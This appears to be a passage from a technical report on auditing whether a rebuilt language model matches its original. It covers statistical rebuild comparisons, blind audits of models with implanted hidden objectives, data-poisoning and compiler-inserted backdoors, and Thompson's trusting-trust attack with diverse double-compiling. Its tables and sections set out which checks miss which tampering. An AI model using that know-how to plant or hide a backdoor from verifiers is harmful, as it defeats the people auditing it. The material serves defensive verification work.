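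A verifier could do better by looking only at pictures on which all the honest networks agree. Eight unexpected answers there would be more suspicious than eight on pictures where honest networks disagree anyway. To learn how many such answers are normal, the verifier can leave out each honest network in turn and count how often it contradicts the others' unanimous answer. Mei and colleagues' test works similarly, first removing the shift that affects all replies and then counting the outliers.

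### Paying for the comparison

Simulating one year of climate takes a couple of hours on fewer than a thousand processor cores, and all 151 simulations can run at once. Training a language model takes far longer. Thirty runs like OPEN-1B's would take more than two years on its 48 GPUs.

Reproducible arithmetic accounts for most of that time, and a statistical comparison doesn't need it. With ordinary PyTorch, the 30 runs would take about four months. But the comparison is still a poor choice for a developer who can plan ahead. In the time its one reproducible run took, Gensyn could have trained about seven ordinary models. Seven honest rebuilds can't produce a p-value below 12.5 percent, whereas exact replay can expose a single altered document. CertiSum strengthens the case for exact replay, because its slowdown adds less time than one additional run would.

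Once a model has been trained without exact arithmetic, testers must choose between an expensive comparison and a weaker one. One way to save money is to pool the spread from similar experiments. Chang and colleagues pooled it across 25 datasets, which made up for having only three seeds for each. Pooling assumes that the variation is about the same for every dataset.

Another option is to start the rebuilds from a shared checkpoint partway through training. But the more of the run the rebuilds share, the smaller the spread between them, so the test would reject too many honest models. Sharing a checkpoint also leaves the training before it unchecked.

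Small models are the substitute that takes the least compute. A verifier could train 30 small models with the trusted toolchain and 30 with the suspect one, then compare the two groups. A compiler that miscalculates a common operation, or a data loader that repeats every tenth document, could well affect models of any size. The climate test uses a similar shortcut, because one year is too short to establish a climate but long enough to reveal many errors.

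The tolerance itself is harder to transfer. When Banerjee and colleagues adjusted only the final layer of a large pretrained image model, networks with different seeds disagreed on about 0.6 percent of the pictures, a tenth of the figure for small networks trained from scratch. The difference comes mostly from the training method, but it shows how little one setup may reveal about another. Among van der Wal and colleagues' language models, the two runs that went wrong were both of the largest size, so results from the smaller models would not have predicted the failures. Some faults also appear only at full scale, like the one at ByteDance that vanished when the engineers used half as many machines. Someone tampering with the toolchain could also make it behave normally during small runs.

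### Searching for a difference

All these comparisons use prompts that the tester chose in advance. An investigator can instead ask a question, study the answer and follow up on anything odd. Researchers test how well this works with blind audits. They train a model to have a hidden objective or habit, then see whether an investigator who doesn't know what it is can discover it.

*AuditBench* (2026) provides 56 models for this purpose, with 14 kinds of implanted behavior. Some defer to the user too readily, some oppose the regulation of AI, and some have a secret loyalty to a country or bloc. The investigator is an AI agent that questions the model over several turns and then states what it thinks the hidden behavior is. It can use three kinds of tools:

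- Black-box tools change how the investigator prompts the model. In prefilling, for example, the investigator writes the beginning of the model's answer and lets it continue.
- White-box tools inspect or modify the numbers inside the model while it runs.
- Scaffolded black-box tools add a second language model that invents many different inputs for the black-box techniques.

Agents with scaffolded black-box tools were the most successful. For these behaviors, trying many varied prompts was evidently more useful than looking inside the model. That is encouraging for a verifier who has no access to the weights, but a backdoor may be harder to find than a secret loyalty, because a secret loyalty can influence the answers to many questions while a backdoor may respond to only one phrase. If the backdoor checks for a digital signature, no efficient search by questioning will find it.

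For a rebuild, the investigator can concentrate on differences from the reference model and doesn't have to decide what would be strange in isolation. But the search will nearly always find differences, even if both models were trained honestly. McCoy and colleagues' BERT models differed on sentences with swapped subject and object, which could have looked like sabotage, but the only cause was the random seed.

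The solution is to treat a discovery as a hypothesis and test it with new prompts, given to both the rebuild under suspicion and the honest rebuilds. If several honest rebuilds show the same behavior, it is part of the normal variation. If none does, the ranking described above gives a p-value, provided that the investigator chose the prompts before seeing any model's answers to them. Each additional suspicion tested adds another chance of a false alarm, so the threshold must become stricter. With only 19 honest rebuilds, the p-value cannot fall below 5 percent, which is too weak for an investigator who has tested ten suspicions.

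## Which criteria would reveal an altered toolchain

A checker who knew what had changed in a toolchain could choose a test to match. Usually nobody knows, so it helps to go through the kinds of alteration in advance and ask which of the six criteria would expose each one. Alterations differ in where they enter and what they affect:

1. Small arithmetic error: a chip or kernel returns slightly wrong numbers during training.
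2. Changed rule: the program computes the loss or updates the weights differently from the recipe.
3. Changed data: the data loader adds, drops or reorders training examples.
4. Edited checkpoint: somebody changes the weights after training has ended.
5. Compiler backdoor: the weights stay intact, but the software that turns them into a fast program for users adds a hidden behavior.
6. Shared alteration: the same change affects both the reference model and the rebuild.

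The table gives the result for every combination. In the first five rows, only one of the two models comes from an altered toolchain. A criterion "detects" an alteration only if it would also pass an honest rebuild, because a test that fails everything gives no information. "Detects if large" means the effect must exceed the variation among honest rebuilds. The column for identical bits applies when reproducible arithmetic is available, and the other columns apply when it is not. "Close weights" means replaying segments from saved checkpoints. E marks a result that rests at least partly on experiments, and A marks one that rests on argument.

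| Alteration | Identical bits | Close weights | Same output on every input | Loss curves | Evaluation scores | Item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small arithmetic error | detects (E) | detects if large (E) | misses (E) | detects if large (E) | detects if large (E) | detects if large (A) |
| Changed loss or optimizer rule | detects (E) | detects if large (E) | misses (E) | detects if large (E) | detects if large (A) | detects if large (A) |
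| Examples added, dropped or reordered | detects (A) | detects if large (E) | misses (E) | detects if large (A) | detects if large (E) | detects if large (A) |
| Checkpoint edited after training | detects (A) | detects if large (A) | detects if large (A) | misses (A) | detects if large (A) | detects if large (E) |
| Compiler backdoor | misses (A) | misses (A) | misses (E) | misses (A) | misses (E) | misses (E) |
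| Alteration shared by both builds | misses (A) | misses (A) | misses (A) | misses (A) | misses (A) | misses (A) |

### Arithmetic errors and changed rules

If the arithmetic is reproducible, any wrong number that reaches the weights changes their hash. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, bitwise comparison revealed the chips' errors. It also exposes changed rules, such as the reset step counter that ByteDance's engineers found.

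Requiring the same output on every input does not help reveal alterations made during training. As Summers and Dinneen's one-bit changes showed, a rebuild without exact arithmetic will fail this criterion whether or not somebody altered the toolchain. Allowing a margin of disagreement on a sample of inputs turns the criterion into an item-by-item test.

Replaying training segments works better. Su and colleagues' gradient test caught every segment that had secretly used lower precision. An ordinary tolerance on differences in the weights often failed to catch a targeted attack when segments were long.

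Loss curves reveal only some of these changes. Most of Tyagi and colleagues' simulated hardware faults left the final loss within the normal range, although some of the affected models did worse on language tests. During the development of OPEN-1B, changes to the training rule appeared in the logs in very different ways. Donaghy and colleagues first let the model learn the step size it used to round its weights to 8-bit integers. After about 2,000 steps, the gradient in the first part of the network grew more than a thousandfold beyond a norm of 1, while the rest trained normally. The problem disappeared when the program calculated the step size directly from the weights. In another case, the gradient began to rise slowly only at about step 25,000 and continued until the team changed the design. Somebody comparing the old and new designs over the first 20,000 steps could have taken them for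 equivalent.

A changed training rule can also have little effect on average results. If it gives extra weight to a few rare examples, the model may learn something new from them and otherwise behave as before. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which a malicious loss function planted a backdoor. *(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious add-on to the training software can alter a model during training, and notes that signed or reproducibly built packages do not prevent this. Signatures and reproducible builds establish which package the user installed, but not what it does to the model. An exact replay of the training without the add-on would produce different weights.

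Scores and item-by-item comparisons should reveal a changed rule if it makes the model learn noticeably worse or changes many of its answers. The climate researchers' test found real programming errors this way, and the argument for language models is by analogy with that result.

### What a few hundred documents can do

An extra document changes the gradient at the step that uses it, and so changes every later state of the model. With exact arithmetic, adding, dropping or moving one example is therefore enough to cause a mismatch. Donaghy and colleagues claim on these grounds that their audit can detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data. The reasoning is sound as long as an auditor replays the affected step.

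A backdoor may need very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents could plant a backdoor in models of every size they trained, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. For the largest, the documents were only 0.00016 percent of the training text. The backdoors were simple (the main one made the model produce gibberish after a trigger), and more complex behavior might take more documents.

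As training runs grow, the number of documents needed barely rises, so their share of the text shrinks and tests that average over all the text become less useful. In a run the size of OPEN-1B's, 250 such documents would raise the average loss by only about two millionths of a nat.

Comparing weights also detects only larger changes. One of the additions that Choi and colleagues detected by replaying segments of GPT-2's training contained 24.6 million tokens, almost 60 times as many as the 250 documents combined. Benchmark scores can reveal a wholesale change in the data, such as a different way of cleaning web pages. But when Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor by fine-tuning, the model did about as well on standard benchmarks as one fine-tuned on clean data. Comparing answers to ordinary questions one by one should also miss such a backdoor, because those questions do not contain the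 trigger.

Partial replay is more promising. If an attacker scatters 250 documents at random over OPEN-1B's training, an auditor who replays eight of the roughly 810 stretches between checkpoints has about a 92 percent chance of covering at least one of the documents. The chance is lower if the documents are bunched together, but Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs multiple updates to learn a backdoor, which would make it harder for an attacker to confine all the documents to a single step.

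Reordering the training documents is a special case because the set of documents stays the same. Clifford and colleagues cite an attack that planted a backdoor this way. If the recipe fixes the order, a thorough reshuffle will show in the loss curves, because the two runs will no longer have easy and hard batches at the same steps. Moving only a few documents will barely change the curves.

### Weights edited after training

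Editing the finished weights doesn't change the training log, so a hash comparison can reveal the edit but the loss curve cannot. The checker replays the last stretch of training, hashes the result, and compares that hash with the hash of the file that users download. The checker has to use the downloaded file because an alteration can enter even while the developer saves the model. The 2025 survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* mentions incident reports of model files that acquired hidden branches only when they were saved.

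Without exact arithmetic, an edit is visible in the weights only if it is larger than the drift that builds up over the last stretch. If the unedited checkpoint still exists, the checker can also send the same inputs to both models and compare the outputs. This is one of the few cases where functional equivalence is useful, because an honest copy would give identical outputs on the same software. Random queries find an edit that affects many inputs, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient series of queries can find certain backdoors.

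Output probabilities recorded before the edit are more sensitive than scores. Chauvin and colleagues used them to detect a single step of fine-tuning. But if the checker has only a retrained model to compare with, the normal differences between training runs will hide small edits.

### A compiler that changes the deployed program

Before a company offers a model to users, engineers often pass it through a compiler that rearranges the calculations to run faster on a particular chip. Clifford and colleagues showed that a malicious compiler can add a backdoor without changing the model's response to any ordinary input. The trigger they used for text did not appear anywhere in Wikipedia.

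A compiler can activate a backdoor in a model without being malicious. Chen, Peng and colleagues (*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, 2025) built models whose backdoor was inactive until an official, unmodified compiler processed them. Compilation did not change the models' predictions on clean inputs.

All six criteria miss a malicious compiler's backdoor. Comparing weights can't detect it because the compiler doesn't change them, and comparing loss logs can't because the log was complete before compilation began. Tests of the deployed program miss the backdoor because the program answers ordinary questions correctly, and Chen and colleagues' models pass these tests for the same reason. If a faulty compiler garbled ordinary answers, comparing scores or individual answers would reveal it.

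Chen and colleagues distinguish three standards for a compiler: the same numerical outputs on every input, the same decision on every input, and the same decision on a sample of inputs. The compilers they examined failed the strictest standard even with ordinary models, because they rearrange calculations, which changes the rounding. Nobody can check every input, so in practice only the third standard can be tested, and the team's backdoored models passed it.

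The remedy for a malicious compiler is to extend bitwise comparison to the deployed program. If compilation is deterministic, several parties can compile the same weights and compare the results. The survey adds that they can compare the intermediate forms the compiler produces. This fits Clifford and colleagues' conclusion that their backdoor can be reliably detected only at the stage where the compiler inserts it.

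This check would miss Chen and colleagues' attack, because everyone who compiles the attacker's weights with the official compiler gets the same backdoored program. The fault is in the weights, which the attacker crafted to exploit the compiler's rounding. Replaying the declared training and comparing the weights should expose the attack, since the declared training would not produce the crafted weights.

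### Thompson's compiler

All six criteria compare the rebuild with the reference model, so none can detect an alteration that both share. Paul Karger and Roger Schell described a version of this problem in 1974 in a security study of the Multics operating system, and Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made it famous in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. Wheeler (2009) recounts this history and develops a countermeasure in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*.

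Thompson modified a C compiler to add a backdoor when it compiled the login program, and to add both modifications when it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete all traces of the attack from the source code. Anyone who recompiled the clean source would use the modified compiler, which would reinsert the attack.

Reading the source therefore does not reveal the attack, and rebuilding the compiler with itself gives a perfect match. Wheeler (2010) reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never noticed. Thompson had also altered the disassembler, which displays a program's machine instructions in readable form, to hide the added code.

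### How a second compiler exposes the attack

Compiling the source with a different compiler and directly comparing the results does not reveal an altered compiler, because even two unaltered compilers translate the same source into different instructions. One may double a number by adding it to itself and the other by multiplying it by two. The resulting programs do the same job, but their bits differ, and proving that two large programs do the same job is extremely hard.

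Diverse double-compiling, an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998, gets around this with a second round of compilation. Let A be the suspect compiler, s its published source code and T a different compiler that can also translate s. In the simplest case, where A is supposed to have compiled itself, the check has three steps:

1. Compile s with T, which gives a new compiler X.
2. Compile s with X, which gives a new compiler Y.
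3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X and A will almost certainly differ in their bits, because different compilers produced them. But if A contains no hidden code, both implement s, so they must translate any given program in the same way. Y, the result of compiling s with X, should therefore be identical to what A produces when it compiles s, which is A itself. If A does contain hidden code, Y will lack it, because the check never runs A.

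The method avoids the hard problem of determining whether two different programs behave alike by checking whether two files are identical, which is easy. It requires that the compiler described by s be deterministic and that T interpret the programming language as s expects. T can be slow and have few features, since it needs to compile only one program. It may even contain malicious code, as long as that code does not affect this compilation.

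Wheeler tested the method on four compilers. It exposed a Lisp compiler that had been deliberately corrupted. For GCC, a large, widely used compiler, he used Intel's compiler as T. The results did not match at first. After a long search, Wheeler found that GCC's build process had reused a library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it. Once he corrected this, the files were bit-for-bit identical. As with a mismatch between two models, the initial mismatch showed that something was wrong but not whether it was malicious.

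The check fails if T contains the same attack as A. Wheeler recommends choosing a T with a different origin, perhaps one written before A existed, and running it on different hardware. The defender can choose T at the last moment or write one in secret, so an attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might pick, in exactly the same way.

Two compilers are very unlikely to contain Thompson's attack by coincidence, but two teams may well make the same honest mistake, such as misreading a difficult passage of a specification. Wheeler discusses an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which different programmers wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

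### What carries over to training

Diverse double-compiling applies directly to the ordinary compilers in a training toolchain, which translate the data loader, the training code and the kernels. But the checker needs each compiler's source code, and may be unable to get it for a proprietary GPU compiler.

The central idea carries over to training, but the second round does not, because a trained model does not train its successor the way a compiler compiles its next version. Two training programs with different instructions must still produce the same weights if both follow a specification that fixes every rounding. If two teams write such programs independently and the weights match, a fault could go unnoticed only if both programs contained it.

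Rhyner and colleagues' exact sums could make this easier. An exact sum has only one correct result, so each team can add the numbers in any order instead of having to reproduce an order that the specification prescribes. Both teams would still have to agree on the number format, where the program rounds, and how it calculates functions such as exponentials.

Replay on independent hardware provides part of this protection. If an Nvidia chip, driver or compiler corrupted the original run, a replay on an Apple computer would use none of them and would very probably give different bits. The survey discusses a similar proposal for outsourced training, in which several non-colluding cloud providers run the same job and compare checkpoints. They could train smaller models to save money.

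But providers who have never spoken to each other may still install the same library. The faulty PyTorch kernel that ByteDance's engineers found had been in use for seven years. They could find it by comparing runs because it failed only occasionally. If it had made the same mistake every time, all runs using that kernel would have matched.

An earlier model can also carry an alteration into both builds. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which malicious code appears in one version of a compiler's source and disappears from the next. Checking only the source of the versions before and after misses the attack, because the version in between has already infected the compiler. Similarly, if a developer fine-tunes a model that already has a backdoor, an exact replay of the fine-tuning starts from the same backdoored weights, so the auditor has to check the earlier training too.

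### The library that every replay of OPEN-1B shares

OPEN-1B is a good test of how independent a replay is, because its audit software runs on chips from several makers. The table covers a case where the original run used Nvidia chips and the replay uses an Apple computer.

| Part of the toolchain | What the replay uses | Would a fault in the original show? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Another maker's | Yes |
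| Driver and GPU compiler | Another maker's | Yes |
| RepOps code for one type of chip | Another version by the same company | Yes, unless both versions have the fault |
| RepOps rules for all chips | The same | No |
| Data loader and training code | The same | No, but outsiders can read the published code |
| Hashing and comparison | The same company's software | Not reliably |

If RepOps left out the last product in every long sum, the Nvidia and Apple versions would both make this error, and the hashes would still match at every step. The auditor would have confirmed that Gensyn's software gives consistent results, but not that it multiplies matrices correctly.

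Donaghy and colleagues list RepOps among the auditing tools they provide, but also call it proprietary. To rule out a shared fault, an outsider would have to write a second version, which requires a complete description of the arithmetic and permission to use it. It could be very slow and, like Wheeler's T, would need to do only one job, such as replaying a single step.

There is some independent evidence that RepOps works. Donaghy and colleagues trained the same design in ordinary PyTorch, with the same recipe and data order but with 16-bit floating-point numbers instead of 8-bit integers. The loss curves slowly separated and were about 0.2 nats apart after 400 billion tokens. This makes a gross error in RepOps unlikely, but a smaller one could go unnoticed, because the gap is about 100,000 times as large as the effect that 250 odd documents would have on the average loss. The change of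 number format may explain the whole gap, but the comparison cannot distinguish its effect from that of a small fault.

Benchmark scores have the same weakness. OPEN-1B scored lower than OLMo 2 1B, and its much smaller amount of training text can explain the gap. A mild fault in the arithmetic would also lower the score, though there is no sign of one.

An outsider could test single operations more precisely, for example by multiplying random matrices with RepOps and with a standard library in 64-bit arithmetic. A missing product would cause an error far larger than rounding error. This test would catch most accidental faults, but not code that gives wrong results only on chosen inputs.

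### Records to keep in case the original is lost

A company that rebuilds a model because it has lost the weights can apply a criterion only if it kept the records that criterion requires. The sizes below are estimates for a run like OPEN-1B's.

| Criterion | Records needed | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Identical bits | Hash of the final weights, and ideally of every step | 32 bytes each, 2.6 megabytes for all steps |
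| Close weights | Checkpoints with the optimizer's running averages | 16 gigabytes each, 13 terabytes for all 810 |
| Same output on every input | A complete copy of the original model | 6.4 gigabytes in 32-bit format |
| Loss curves | The loss at every step, with all its digits | Less than a megabyte |
| Evaluation scores | Scores, questions, settings and the scoring program | Usually megabytes |
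| Item by item | Each answer, and output probabilities on fixed prompts | 4 gigabytes for 10,000 predictions over a vocabulary of 100,000 |

A matching hash confirms that a rebuild has exactly the original weights, but a mismatch does not show how close the rebuild came. If the original model is gone, functional equivalence cannot be tested, and the model's recorded answers are the nearest substitute. Keeping the evaluation score for each question as well as the total is useful because it allows a paired comparison, which needs far fewer questions than comparing totals.

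Most of these records are tiny compared with the training data, and only the checkpoints take up much storage. A developer who cannot store every checkpoint could keep a few, along with the hashes, the loss log and the output probabilities. Comparing bits, weights or step-by-step losses makes sense only if the rebuild reads the same examples in the same order, so the developer also has to keep the seed and the program that determined that order.

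Wheeler's experience suggests that developers will forget to record something a rebuild needs. He found that many organizations had not recorded enough to regenerate their own compiled programs. Even with Red Hat's help, he had difficulty re-creating the version of GCC in the company's Fedora system. The result could depend on the name of the folder that held the intermediate files. Packages in the same release had sometimes been compiled with different versions of GCC, including unpublished ones.

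A training run that lasts for months can have the same problem if engineers update a driver or library partway through. They therefore have to log the software versions, compiler settings, choice of kernels and number of GPUs for each part of the run. The easiest way to find omissions is to replay a short stretch while the original cluster is still available. Wheeler recommends a similar regeneration check before attempting diverse double-compiling.

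The records also need protection against later changes. If the developer publishes a hash of them during training, or deposits a copy with somebody else, nobody can replace them without being detected once a dispute begins.

### Where the comparison tool comes from

Every criterion uses a program to report whether two things match. If the same people supplied the altered toolchain and that program, it could report a match regardless of the data. Thompson's disassembler shows that an attacker may think to tamper with the checking tools too. Wheeler's method therefore assumes that the checker has good reason to trust the comparison tool and the computer it runs on.

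The computer used for the comparison matters because an altered operating system can give the comparison tool one file and run another. Wheeler's remedy is to shut down the suspect machine and read its storage directly from a different one. The equivalent for a deployed model is to copy the files onto an independent computer and hash them there. Outsiders cannot do this if a company only offers access over the internet, so they have to trust the company's statement about which weights it is running or test the model's answers.

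Replacing the tool that checks for identical bits is much easier than replacing a whole training library, so a checker has little reason to rely on the developer's own tool for the final comparison. Programs for standard hash functions are available from many sources, and a competent programmer can write a new one in a day. The developer has to specify exactly which numbers go into the hash and in what order. The checker can also test the tool by flipping one bit in a copy of the weights and confirming that it reports a mismatch.

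A tolerance requires the comparison tool to do more, which gives its supplier more ways to influence the result. Somebody has to choose the margin, the prompts and the rule for extracting the model's answers. Any one of these choices can greatly affect the result. In Singh's example, a new extraction rule more than doubled a score. Wheeler warns that it can be extremely difficult to show that a difference between two files is harmless when an adversary may have designed it. He prefers to remove the cause of the difference and then require an exact match. Where that is impossible, the checker needs independent sources for the prompts, the scoring program, the comparison tool and the honest rebuilds that set the margin.
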